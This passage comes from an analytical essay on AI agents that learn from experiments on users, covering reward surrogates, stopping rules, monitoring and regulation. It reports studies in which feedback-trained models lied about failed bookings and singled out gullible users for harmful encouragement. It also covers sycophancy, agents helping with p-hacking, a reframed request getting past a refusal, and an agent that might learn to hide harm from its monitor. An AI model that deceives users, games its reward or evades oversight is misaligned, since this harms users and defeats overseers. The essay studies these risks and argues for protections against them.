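Here $\widetilde{\Delta y}$ is the change in a measure, reduced if the evidence for it is weak. The weights $w$ reflect each measure's importance, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for a fall in a guardrail metric, while a rise adds nothing. In the live test, the core measure was the value of goods sold. The guardrail metrics were watch time, sales during live broadcasts, and total sales and orders across the platform.

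Suppose, for example, that every weight and $\lambda$ equal 1 and the changes are left unadjusted. The agent's second strategy raised sales by 2.566 per cent but lowered all four guardrail metrics, by 1.370 points in total, so it scores 1.196. The fifth strategy lowered none of them and scores its full sales gain of 4.829.

None of these terms directly measures the shopper's welfare. Sales are some evidence of it, since people mostly buy things they want. But the formula scores an overpriced purchase higher than the same item at a fair price, and it scores a purchase the shopper regrets the same as one they enjoy. It would also penalise a change that helped people find what they needed and put their phones down sooner, because watch time would fall. Kuaishou could add a term for returned goods, or for purchases that shoppers say they regret a month later.

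### Changing the answer instead of the condition

The drugs in CAST improved a surrogate while harming patients, but a drug does not adjust itself to improve its score. A learning agent does, and it can also influence the person whose reactions supply the score. As a simplification, we can divide an option's effect on the reward into two parts:

$$\Delta r=\Delta h+\Delta b$$

The first part, $\Delta h$, is due to a change in the person's condition, and the second, $\Delta b$, to a change in how they respond to the same condition. If a sleep app persuades people that they slept better than they thought, their ratings may rise even though their sleep hasn't improved. Medical trials have a milder version of this problem, because patients who know they got the new drug may report feeling better. Investigators deal with it by blinding, which means hiding who received which treatment so that $\Delta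 b$ is about the same in both arms. Nobody can hide a conversation from the person having it, and training rewards the agent for an increase in either part.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration, in simulation, that training on user ratings can teach a model to act against users' interests. The researchers trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. One model learned to tell users that a failed travel booking had gone through. In therapy-like conversations, the researchers made as few as 2 per cent of the simulated users gullible enough to reward the model for encouraging a harmful desire, such as taking drugs. The model learned to recognise these users and encourage their harmful desires, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

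An average reward can hide such targeting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sensible advice gets a reward of 0.5 from every user, while harmful encouragement gets 1 from the gullible 2 per cent and −1 from the rest. Giving everyone sensible advice yields an average of 0.5, and giving everyone encouragement yields −0.96. A model that encourages only the gullible users and gives the rest sensible advice averages 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.51. This average is only 0.01 higher than when everyone gets sensible advice, but the model harms one user in fifty.

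The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried worked only partly. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. When a second model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking model stopped lying about failed bookings but began talking users out of booking. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no difference between the manipulative models and the originals.

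Later evidence from real people, including the GPT-4o update five months after this paper, supports the broader concern about user feedback. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that people rated a sycophantic model's answers about 9 per cent higher in quality and trusted the model more. A model can therefore earn better ratings by flattering everyone, without first finding the most susceptible users. This evidence does not show that any released model has learned to single out those users.

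Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared the immediate and longer-term effects of sycophantic chatbots. In their three-week study of 1,364 people, participants discussed personal problems every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, while a control group used none. After each session, users of the sycophantic chatbot felt better and more understood than users of the neutral one, and found the conversation more helpful. Over the three weeks, however, they were less satisfied with their real social lives, at 5.51 on a 7-point scale compared with 5.70. In a separate study, 54.6 per cent of 500 people chose the sycophantic chatbot after trying all three.

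An agent that adapted to session ratings or to people's choices would have moved users towards the sycophantic version. The difference in social satisfaction needs confirmation, because it was small and the researchers had planned social satisfaction only as an exploratory measure. But it shows that session ratings can be a poor guide to effects outside the conversation.

### Two weeks without AI

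In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured welfare more directly. They randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, using a browser extension to block the main services. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely, by 0.10 standard deviations, and met more people in person. Two weeks after the study ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. By then the two-week group also felt more competent and more in control of their lives, though neither effect had been apparent when the two weeks ended. The study found no significant effect on emotional state or broader well-being.

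Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and all of them used it for at least 15 minutes a day. By a measure such as daily use, ChatGPT was serving them well. Some said that without it they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help, which may be part of why they felt less lonely. Loneliness was also self-reported, but to outside researchers rather than to a model that could learn to influence the answers.

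The participants knew what they were giving up. All had been willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so the study may have missed the people who depend on it most. About 26 per cent of the one-day group left before the final survey, compared with 14 per cent of the two-week group. The trial compared using AI with not using it, so it doesn't show which version of a chatbot is best for people. An operator could find out by giving the same questionnaire to users of different versions.

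### Checking the quick measure before adapting

An agent should therefore not adapt on a quick measure until its operator has checked that measure against a slower one that is closer to what people want for themselves. The operator should choose the slower measure in advance, assign people to several arms with fixed probabilities, and record both measures for the same people. If the arms that do better on the quick measure do no worse on the slow one, the agent may adapt among similar options. The comparison should include an arm that might score well for the wrong reason, such as a flattering chatbot, but the operator should try that arm only on volunteers who have agreed to it.

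"No worse" needs a margin, which could come from the limit on each person's expected loss. Suppose the operator wants to rule out an average loss of more than 0.1 standard deviations on the slow measure. For an 80 per cent chance of doing so when there is really no loss, each group needs

$$n=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2}{0.1^2}\approx 1{,}570$$

people. A large service could easily manage this. Checking a susceptible group that makes up 2 per cent of users is harder, because finding 1,570 of them for each arm would mean screening about 78,500 users per arm. The extra effort is worthwhile if the agent can recognise these people and treat them differently.

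Cursor couldn't wait three months to check each version of Composer, because a new one may be ready in five hours. It could keep a random group of users on one version and compare them with users who get each new version. That would test the whole process of training on the reward, including any tricks the model had learned. The check would have to continue while the agent kept learning, because a measure that was reliable for the old options might fail for new ones. If the operator later trained the agent on the slow measure too, it would need another independent measure for the check.

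The check can stop at an outcome that people would recognise as what they wanted, such as sleeping better or still knowing the lesson a month later. This holds even if every slow measure is itself a surrogate, as a loneliness questionnaire is for something else. Sometimes the quick measure is already an outcome people wanted, as when an agent rearranges a menu and records whether people find the setting they were looking for. A brief follow-up would then be enough.

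During the check, the operator can keep comparing admissible options by assigning people to them with fixed probabilities. Some people will still get the worse option, but a misleading score will not cause the agent to give it to a growing share of them.

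## Monitoring and stopping an experiment that changes itself

A slower check on the reward protects people only if somebody reads the results while the experiment is running and can end it. Investigators who look too rarely leave patients on a harmful treatment longer than necessary, but those who look too often will eventually see a difference that isn't there.

### Why looking more often misleads

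Suppose a school compares two equally good lessons, tests for a difference at the 5 per cent level and stops as soon as the result is significant. If it looks only once, at the end, the chance of a false alarm is 5 per cent. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* reports that the chance rises to 8 per cent with two equally spaced looks, 14 per cent with five, 19 per cent with ten and 53 per cent with a thousand. If the school keeps looking for as long as it takes, a false alarm is certain. Five separate experiments would have a 23 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. The chance is lower for five looks at one experiment because each look mostly reuses earlier results.

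The problem grows with the number of changes an agent tests. Suppose it tests 100 changes, the number AgentX put live in three weeks, and none has any effect. If it checks each one ten times in this way, about 19 will look significant at some point, and roughly half of those will look like improvements.

In a group sequential design, investigators plan the looks in advance and demand stronger evidence, so that the risk over the whole trial stays at 5 per cent. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* describes the two classic rules. The statistician Stuart Pocock's rule requires the same number of standard errors at every look. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's rule starts with a very high requirement and lowers it as the data build up. With $K$ equally spaced looks, the difference at look $k$ must exceed

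$$u_k=C\sqrt{K/k}$$

standard errors, and for five looks $C$ is about 2.04. The table applies both rules to the earlier lesson trial, which had 93 pupils per group and an average pass rate of 60 per cent.

| Look | Pupils per group so far | Standard errors needed (Pocock) | Standard errors needed (O'Brien–Fleming) | Gap in pass rates needed (O'Brien–Fleming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 2.41 | 4.56 | 72 points |
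| 2 | 37 | 2.41 | 3.23 | 37 points |
| 3 | 56 | 2.41 | 2.63 | 24 points |
| 4 | 74 | 2.41 | 2.28 | 18 points |
| 5 | 93 | 2.41 | 2.04 | 15 points |

The O'Brien–Fleming rule requires few extra participants, because its threshold at the final analysis is close to the 1.96 standard errors of an ordinary test. *Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy*, the plan for a trial of when to start dialysis in intensive care, set significance levels of 0.15, 1.81 and 4.37 per cent for its three analyses. The two interim analyses raised the required number of patients from 546 to 560. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* found a similarly small increase for online experiments. With one interim analysis, the maximum sample rose from 500 to between 502 and 519, depending on the stopping rule.

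Investigators can write down a spending function instead of fixing the date of every look. The function sets how much of the 5 per cent risk the trial may use up by each stage. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* explains that investigators may then change the number and timing of the looks during the trial.

### Harm, benefit and futility

In CAST, the trial of heart rhythm drugs, the investigators stopped two drugs for harm. Stopping for benefit spares the remaining patients a treatment that is clearly worse. Stopping for futility ends a trial that probably won't answer its question. If the two groups of pupils have identical pass rates halfway through the lesson trial, the chance of a significant result at the end is about 21 per cent even if one lesson is 20 points better, and about 0.5 per cent if the lessons are equally good.

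Stopping for harm can reasonably require less evidence than stopping for benefit. A hospital needs good evidence before it adopts a new drug, but it can abandon one on a strong suspicion if the usual treatment is safe. The same applies to most software, but not to the artificial lung for newborns, because the usual treatment there was not safe.

Early stopping also exaggerates the effect. According to the table, the school can stop at the second look only if the pass rates differ by about 37 points or more. If the real difference is 20 points, about one trial in 14 will stop there by luck, and the difference estimated in each of those trials will be nearly double the real one or more. Baas and colleagues accept that early stopping can bias estimates, but argue that investigators who plan their stopping rules can anticipate and manage the bias.

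An agent that builds each new version on the apparent winner carries the exaggeration in that winner's measured gain into the next round. Its operator should therefore run a new test comparing the final version with the original, instead of adding up the gains from each round.

### The committee that sees the results

The data monitoring committee in *The Early and Intensive Motor Training for Spinal Cord Injury Trial* had a statistician, an experienced trialist, a doctor who researched spinal injuries, a research physiotherapist who knew the treatment, and an epidemiologist. A committee's charter must state whether the members will know which group received which treatment, and when they may consider stopping the trial for futility.

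*Data and Safety Monitoring Board Best Practices in Clinical Trials* recommends that a statistician independent of the sponsor write two reports for each meeting, one open and one closed. Only the closed report, which is for the committee, reveals which arm is which. The reports can cover recruitment, side effects, deaths and how well the treatments are working.

Investigators don't see the closed report. *Adaptive Designs*, a review of trials in inflammatory bowel disease, points out that knowing which treatment is ahead could influence how investigators assess patients.

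Many trials have run without a monitoring committee. Baas and colleagues cite a review of 1,772 randomised trials published in leading journals before 2005, of which only 576 used a monitoring committee or interim analyses.

### Does adapting ask too much of the committee?

In a 2026 commentary in *Clinical Trials*, the statistician Janet Wittes objected to the burden that adaptive designs place on committee members. As Baas and colleagues describe it, she argues that the members face an overwhelming amount of nuance. They reply that this mistakes the committee's role. When the protocol sets out every adaptation, the members only have to check that the trial follows it and that patients are safe. They aren't expected to reconsider the algorithm's statistical merits midway. If they depart from the algorithm without a clear safety reason, they can raise the false alarm rate and make the results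 impossible to interpret.

Baas and colleagues concede that committee members must understand how the adaptations affect the data, which can be hard. Suppose an adaptive rule has put 150 people on arm A and 50 on arm B, with six serious side effects on A and three on B. Arm A has twice as many cases but a lower rate, 4 per cent against 6. If the rule began to favour A only recently, the people on A have also had less time, on average, to develop side effects. A committee can cope with this if a good statistician explains it, so the objection seems to support better briefing rather than fixed designs.

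The reply works less well for learning agents, because it assumes that somebody specified the adaptations. In the trial of *My Back Exercise app*, an exercise programme for people with back pain, the board meets once a year and uses decision rules written in advance to advise whether to keep each arm. Composer could go through about 1,750 versions between meetings. When an agent invents its own options or rewrites its reward, as YouTube's agents do, a committee can't just check that the experiment is following the plan, because the plan doesn't specify what the agent will do next.

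### An experimenter that sees everything

Nobody can blind a learning agent, because it needs the results to learn. The computer that applies Thompson's rule in a medical trial also receives every result, but it can only change the odds of a patient getting each treatment. An agent built on a language model may also be able to choose which days to count, which measure to report, whether to extend a test and how to ask users for a rating. If so, it combines jobs that trial designers deliberately keep separate.

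Daley and colleagues found that Meta's ABTest Agent sometimes helped employees with p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. In some sessions, it recommended techniques such as removing data from unfavourable days. Some employees had asked whether their version came out ahead in any seven-day period, or whether the agent could find a valid reason to drop a particular date.

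Dropping even one day of data can more than double the chance of a false positive. Suppose a useless change runs for 14 days with the same number of users each day. The chance that it looks like a significant improvement is 2.5 per cent. That rises to about 6 per cent if the analyst always drops the new version's worst day, and to about 12 per cent if the analyst always drops its two worst days.

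Meta now audits completed sessions for searches across measures or time periods, for exclusions made after the fact, and for experiments that someone extended after seeing the results. Employees may look anywhere when tracing a fault, but a launch decision should rest on measures, criteria and a duration chosen before the experiment began.

Daley and colleagues cite *Do Claude Code and Codex P-hack?* (Asher, Malzahn and colleagues, 2026) as showing that a reframed request, such as one for valid reasons to exclude a date, can get round a coding agent's refusal to p-hack. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) summarises that work and a similar study as finding that explicit prompting could make agents inflate their estimates, while ordinary or slanted wording caused only modest shifts.

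Later results suggest that even ordinary wording can lead agents to report false findings. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four leading agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero, and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a significant result between 54 and 98 per cent of the time. Some tried to correct for the number of analyses they had run, but this didn't solve the problem, because they had also let the data guide which analyses to count. The agents probably did worse here because they could choose the hypothesis as well as the method.

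Gunsilius and colleagues also offer a remedy. They reset the agent, run it again on many subsamples of the data, and record how often it chooses the same analysis. Let $\lambda$ be how often it does so when the result looks favourable, divided by how often it does so overall. By Bayes' rule, if there is no real effect,

$$P(p\le\alpha\mid\text{chosen})=\frac{P(\text{chosen}\mid p\le\alpha)\,P(p\le\alpha)}{P(\text{chosen})}=\lambda\alpha$$

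If the agent is twice as likely to choose an analysis when its result looks good, a reported p-value of 0.04 should be doubled to 0.08. In simulations, this correction brought the false alarm rate back to nearly 5 per cent.

An operator can correct for selective analysis by rerunning an agent that analyses finished data. An agent that experiments on people also determines what data is collected, because each result affects how it treats the next person. Rerunning it would require new people, so the operator has to prevent selective analysis in advance.

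### Checking constantly without fooling oneself

A website receives results all day, and its operator may want to stop a bad version at any moment rather than wait for one of five planned looks. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) develops p-values that remain valid however often the operator checks the results and whenever the operator decides to stop.

Methods of this kind resemble a bet. Pair each pupil who gets lesson A with one who gets lesson B, and ignore the pairs in which both pass or both fail. If the lessons are equally good, A wins half of the remaining pairs. A gambler starts with £1 and stakes a fifth of the current fortune on A each time, so a win multiplies the fortune by 1.2 and a loss by 0.8. If the lessons are equally good, the bets are fair, and nobody can expect to get rich from fair bets. For any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

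$$P\left(\text{the fortune ever reaches } 1/\alpha\right)\le\alpha$$

The chance of ever reaching £20 is therefore at most 5 per cent, even if the gambler goes on forever and checks after every pair. If pass rates are really 70 per cent for A and 50 per cent for B, the fortune typically reaches £20 after about 50 pairs with a winner, or about 100 pairs in all. An ordinary test with the number of pupils fixed in advance needs about 73 per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that A is better. A school that wants to be free to stop at any time will therefore usually need more pupils.

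Adobe built a related method into its commercial testing service. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes tests of the method on thousands of real experiments and on simulated data.

Always-valid methods correct for repeated looks at a comparison chosen in advance. They don't protect against an agent that looks through 20 measures and reports the best. If the measures are independent, the change affects none of them, and each has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, at least one will look significant 64 per cent of the time. The agent would have to name its measure first or divide the permitted risk of a false positive among all 20.

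### Harms too rare for a guardrail

Guardrail metrics are the usual protection against harm in online experiments, but most of them are averages, which can miss harm to a small share of users. If a new version of a shopping app with 100 million users drove away one in 10,000, it would lose 10,000 people, but sales would fall by only about 0.01 per cent. The estimate of A/B Agent's effect on sales had a margin of error of more than two percentage points in either direction, which is too wide to detect a fall that small.

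Even a direct count of the harm requires a great many users. If $p_0$ is the usual rate of the harm and $p_1$ the rate under the new version, each group needs

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)\,]}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

users for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The table shows what this means when the new version adds one case per 10,000 people.

| How often the harm happens anyway | Users needed | What they provide |
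|---|---|---|
| Never | 30,000 on the new version | A 95 per cent chance of at least one case |
| 1 in 10,000 | 235,000 on each version | An 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase |
| 1 in 100 | 15.6 million on each version | An 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase |

The first figure comes from $1-0.9999^n=0.95$ instead of the formula, and it holds only if somebody recognises the case. A mental health crisis is closer to the other rows, because some users would have had one anyway. Large services have enough users for the second row, but an agent that changes its behaviour every few hours may never give that many people the same version for long enough.

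Committees that monitor clinical trials receive reports of individual deaths and serious side effects as well as averages, and a doctor can often judge from the details whether the treatment was to blame. An operator of an AI agent can also review individual cases if users have an easy way to report harm and a person reads the reports. A single conversation in which a chatbot encourages someone to stop taking their medicine is reason to act. Severe harms therefore need a stopping rule that is based on individual cases and doesn't require statistical significance.

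### Monitoring in health apps and in Utah

Some digital-health trials already combine a learning algorithm with a plan for its failure. HeartSteps, a programme that encourages walking, uses a bandit algorithm to decide several times a day whether to suggest activity. Oralytics uses a similar algorithm to decide twice a day whether to send a prompt about toothbrushing. Its designers keep the probability of a prompt between 0.2 and 0.8, so that neither choice is ever certain and analysts can later compare prompting with not prompting.

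Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe the safeguards for the Oralytics trial in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*. They want an algorithm to protect participants and produce data that researchers can use afterwards. Before the trial, the team lists possible problems and writes a fallback for each. For example, if a phone can't fetch a new schedule of prompts, it uses one it already has. During the trial, software checks for these problems and alerts the staff.

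These safeguards suit an algorithm that only chooses whether to send a message written by people. They detect malfunctions, but they would not set off an alarm if the algorithm worked perfectly and optimized a misleading reward. The operator therefore also needs stopping rules based on how participants are doing.

Utah has tried loosening human oversight in stages. *Becker's Hospital Review* reported in October 2026 on a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription in advance for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

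Advance approval protects those 100 patients directly, but a clean record is weak evidence that rare mistakes won't occur. If the physician finds no error in 100 prescriptions, the true rate could still be nearly 3 per cent, and after 500 it could still be 0.6 per cent. A one-in-10,000 error has only about a 5 per cent chance of appearing among the first 500 patients. The pilot's main protection against severe harm is therefore probably its short list of permitted treatments, all applied to the skin.

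If an agent keeps learning, the operator should also go back to an earlier stage of checking after a large change in its behaviour, because the first 500 decisions are evidence about the version that made them. Small updates could add up to a large change, so the operator should compare the agent with the last version that people checked fully, not just with yesterday's.

### A monitor the agent cannot influence

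Before an agent experiments on people, its operator should set the rules for stopping it and give a monitor that the agent cannot influence the power to apply them. The rules should state which results count as harm, benefit or futility, how often to test for them, and which data may be excluded. They should also limit the number of people the agent may involve and each person's expected loss. The agent may still use the results to choose among permitted options, but it must not be able to alter the rules, the records or the switch that turns it off.

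The monitor also needs a full record of what the agent tried, because a final report can look sound when the search behind it was not. In experiments by Miao and colleagues, AI agents with opposing beliefs analysed the same data on four disputed questions, such as whether immigration weakens support for the welfare state. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models and reported one, with no instruction to reach a particular result. The two sides' results differed little in the first round but diverged as the agents searched, and the agents chose final results that suited their beliefs. Even so, 86 per cent of the reports passed an AI reviewer's check for major errors, and most human reviewers passed 31 of a sample of 40.

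The agent shouldn't brief the monitor either. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal analysis work with an AI agent. For each of several decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. On the analytical decisions, the specialists followed the agent 86 per cent of the time. When asked to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. A monitor briefed by the agent may likewise come to share its view without noticing. Fixed code, like the programs that calculate results at Meta, should give the monitor figures straight from the records, and users' reports of harm should reach the monitor without passing through the agent.

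Training can also let the agent influence the monitor indirectly. If each forced stop lowers the agent's reward, the agent may learn to avoid being stopped, and the easiest way may be to hide harm from the monitor. Composer learned to make broken calls because Cursor discarded the examples that contained them. An operator that trains the agent on the monitor's verdicts needs another independent check, just as it does after training on a slow measure.

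Code can apply the numerical rules within seconds, which is necessary when a training cycle takes only five hours. People still need to review anything the rules don't cover, and they need enough time to do it. If the reviewers meet weekly, the agent should be allowed to change only as much in a week as they can examine. For menu layouts, an automatic rule and an occasional review by another team would be enough. An agent that gives health advice should have monitors who don't work for the operator.

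The plan also has to state what people will receive after the experiment stops. Returning shoppers to last month's ranking is easy, but someone who has followed an experimental sleep schedule for three weeks may need help changing back, and someone who talks to a chatbot every night may be distressed if its manner changes suddenly. For both, the safest fallback may be a gradual return to the usual version, with a person available to answer questions.

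Rules that stop an experiment on weak evidence of harm will end some good experiments. If a rule has a 10 per cent false alarm rate, an agent that tests 100 harmless ideas will stop testing about ten of them. The operator can try those ideas again later, and users keep the previous version in the meantime.

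## Outside review and the law

An operator that writes its own stopping rules can relax them once an experiment becomes profitable. To guard against this in medicine, investigators must get approval from an outside committee before they begin. Most operators of learning agents don't need outside approval, because the requirement usually depends on who funds an experiment, what it is for and what kind of product it tests.

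### Which American experiments need approval

The main US regulation on experiments with people is the Common Rule, first published in 1991. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), it governs federally supported research, mainly through institutional review boards. A review board is a committee, usually at a university or hospital, that can approve a study, demand changes or refuse it. At least one member must come from outside the institution, and at least one must be a non-scientist.

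The Common Rule, like the Belmont Report, defines research as aiming to produce generalisable knowledge. Research involves a human subject if the investigator obtains data "through intervention or interaction with an individual" (quoted in Congressional Research Service, *Updated Common Rule*, 2018) or uses private information that identifies someone. Giving a user a new version of an app is plainly an intervention. But a company normally funds its own experiments and runs them only to improve its product, and either fact is enough to put them outside the rule.

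Facebook's experiment on emotions came closer to being covered, because its results appeared in a scientific journal and researchers from Cornell University worked on it. Cornell's review board decided it didn't need to review the study, because Facebook had run the experiment and the university's researchers had seen only the results.

A 2002 Maryland law removes the funding condition, so anyone who does research on people there has to follow the federal rules. In 2014, two Maryland law professors, James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry, argued that Facebook had broken this law. But Maryland kept the federal definition of research, so an operator can still argue that it was only improving its product.

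Medical products have stricter rules. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires board review and consent for clinical studies of drugs and devices, whoever funds them. Whether these rules cover an app can depend on how it is advertised. An app that claims to treat insomnia is a medical device, while one that promises only to encourage healthy sleep habits generally isn't, even if both test the same bedtimes on the same kinds of people.

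Consumer law covers some of what remains. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid, unless the benefits to consumers or to competition outweigh the injury. Under that exception, a large total benefit can excuse a serious loss to a few people, which a limit on each person's loss is meant to prevent. The commission also tends to act only after harm has occurred.

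Senator Mark Warner has tried three times to change the rules for the largest platforms. The Deep Dive's *Bipartisan Group of US Senators Reintroduce Bill to Protect Consumers* describes the 2023 version of the DETOUR Act, which would have required platforms with over 100 million monthly users to disclose behavioural and psychological experiments and get users' informed consent. Each platform would also have needed an independent review board to approve research and review it periodically. The text before the U.S. Congress made protecting users' autonomy and privacy the board's first task, but under the bill that Warner brought to the U.S. Senate, the platform would have designated the board itself. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, and it seems to have had no successor by December 2026.

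As a result, the mildest experiments often get the most review. A university review board looked after the interests of volunteers who compared sequences of coin flips for Auto-Psych, but no law required a board for the people who tried a more flattering version of ChatGPT.

### Europe's rules for testing AI on people

The European Union's AI Act has provisions specifically for testing AI on people. Article 60 lets a developer test a high-risk AI system in real-world conditions, outside the supervised test programmes that the Act calls regulatory sandboxes. The legal category "high-risk" includes many uses of AI in areas such as hiring, credit and education. An AI tutor that assesses pupils at school to choose their next lesson would probably count as high-risk.

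The developer has to submit a testing plan to a national authority. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the developer may normally treat the plan as approved. A test can last up to six months, and the developer can extend it by another six after notifying the authority and explaining why. Qualified people have to oversee the test, and they must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

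Article 61 requires informed consent. Before the test, the developer must explain its purpose, its expected length, any inconvenience and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. Participants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason or suffering any disadvantage, and can ask the developer to delete their personal data immediately and permanently. Withdrawal doesn't affect what the developer has already done, which presumably includes any training that has changed the model. Some law enforcement tests are exempt from the consent requirement.

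The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extended Article 60, which had covered only the Act's list of high-risk uses, to high-risk AI in products such as medical devices. Other laws on testing those products still apply, so a developer can't use Article 60 to avoid the ethics review that a medical device study needs. A new Article 60a lets member states allow tests of AI in a second group of products, which includes cars and aircraft. The developer and the authority must agree on a plan, so the authority's silence doesn't count as approval. Participants in these tests keep the right to consent and to withdraw, but the requirement that decisions be reversible doesn't carry over, probably because some actions, such as a car's turn, can't be undone.

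The amending regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* says the new testing provisions apply from 2 August 2026.

Article 60 has two large gaps for learning agents. It covers tests before a system goes on the market, but a learning agent does most of its experimenting afterwards. It also covers only high-risk systems, which video recommenders, coding assistants and general chatbots usually aren't. The Act does ban manipulative techniques likely to cause significant harm, both during tests and after release, but an experiment can easily leave people worse off without manipulating them.

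The General Data Protection Regulation applies much more widely, since almost any agent that learns from identifiable users processes personal data. An operator needs a legal basis to do this. Consent is one of six, but companies often rely instead on their "legitimate interests", which they must weigh against those of the user. Users have a right to object to processing on that basis. Health data needs an additional justification, which for a commercial app will usually be explicit consent. Operators must also tell people what they use the data for, and assess the risks beforehand if they are likely to be high.

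These duties make it harder to run secret experiments lawfully, but they mostly concern information about a person and only indirectly what the agent does to that person. A pupil who gets a worse lesson has lost something even if the operator handled every record correctly.

### Approving changes before anyone makes them

Regulators of medicines and medical devices have had to decide how to approve something that will change later. For medicines, the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators agree on common standards, endorsed a draft of its E20 guideline, *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), on 25 June 2025. The draft went out for public consultation, which ended in the EU that November, and it still appears to be a draft in December 2026. *ICH E20 Draft Guideline on Adaptive Design for Clinical Trials*, a summary of the draft, describes an adaptive design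 as one that allows "prospectively planned modifications" based on the trial's data, which is close to Baas and colleagues' definition.

EU pharmaceutical groups have complained that justifying an adaptive design under the draft ICH E20 guideline seems to take more effort than justifying a fixed one (Eglovitch, 2026, *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*). Baas and colleagues demand a justification for either choice, which seems fairer because a fixed design can also expose patients to avoidable harm.

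For AI in medical devices, the FDA uses predetermined change control plans, which Congress authorised in 2022. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, the method it will use to develop and test each one, and the likely benefits and risks. The plan for a program that reads chest scans might say that the manufacturer will retrain it on images from new scanners and release the update only if it misses no more tumours than before. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can release such updates without a new application. A change outside the plan may need a new application, and the manufacturer can't use a plan to give the device a new purpose.

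The AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that keep learning after sale. They normally need a new assessment after a substantial modification, but a change doesn't count as substantial if the developer specified it in advance and the first assessment covered it.

Under both arrangements, regulators can approve a range of future versions without seeing each one. Neither quite suits a learning agent, because the maker of the scan reader has to show that an update works before patients depend on it, whereas an agent that explores gives people an option partly to find out whether it works. Anyone who approves a range for exploration should assume that the agent will sometimes use the worst option in it.

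### What a board can read when an agent writes the study

A review board normally reads a finished plan, including the questions that participants will answer. When an agent writes the study after the board has met, the board can review only the limits on what the agent may do.

Bellberry, an Australian ethics committee, approved the study by Wehr and colleagues, and a person checked and launched it. The approval limited the agents to two cognitive tasks and a questionnaire about mental imagery. The agents never received information that identified anyone.

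The approval covered the tools but left their purpose fairly open, so the agents could reuse the same people's data for two further studies. This seems harmless for research on mental imagery. But an agent with an approved mood questionnaire could use it to learn how to relieve sadness, or to learn which sad people spend the most. A board therefore has to approve what the agent may try to find out, as well as what it may show people.

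Prystawski and colleagues report that all of Auto-Psych's experiments were approved under a single Stanford review board protocol, number 20009. In the coin-flip task, what the agents could choose was easy to describe. Eight flips, for example, can produce 256 different sequences, which can be paired in 32,640 ways. A board would not read every pair, and doesn't need to, because they are all harmless for the same reason.

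*Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describes a third system, AutoCog, which ran ten experiments with 250 people. Participants chose between two products after seeing ratings from experts of differing reliability. Researchers wrote the task instructions and set the space of possible experiments. An agent could fill in only the ratings and the experts' reliability, so the worst it could show participants was a strange set of ratings. Software checked each proposal before accepting it.

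These approvals worked because the researchers could state in a sentence or two what made every option safe. That is much harder for a chatbot that writes freely. A board could approve "variations in tone", but this would permit both a brisker greeting and the flattery that OpenAI had to withdraw. A useful test of an approved range is whether two people who have never met the team would agree on which messages fall inside it.

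### Each experiment or a whole range

Approving each experiment lets the board know what people will receive, but it becomes impractical at the speed of the systems described earlier. A board that spent an hour on each of the hundred experiments that YouTube's agents ran in a week would need two or three full-time panels. If Cursor had to wait 30 days for permission to release a version of Composer, its training process could produce 144 newer versions in that time.

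Approving a range is faster, but the board can easily overlook how settings combine. Suppose it lets a sleep app recommend any bedtime up to 1:30 a.m. and any rising time from 5:30 a.m. Each limit looks reasonable, but together they allow a schedule with only four hours in bed. Ten settings with four choices each produce over a million combinations, so the board needs to limit the total effect on a person, as the minimum time in bed did in the earlier example.

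In the earlier notation, the board should approve a range $K$ for a group of people only if every option in it is admissible for each of them and

$$\max_{a\in K}\bigl[v_0(x)-v_a(x)\bigr]\le c$$

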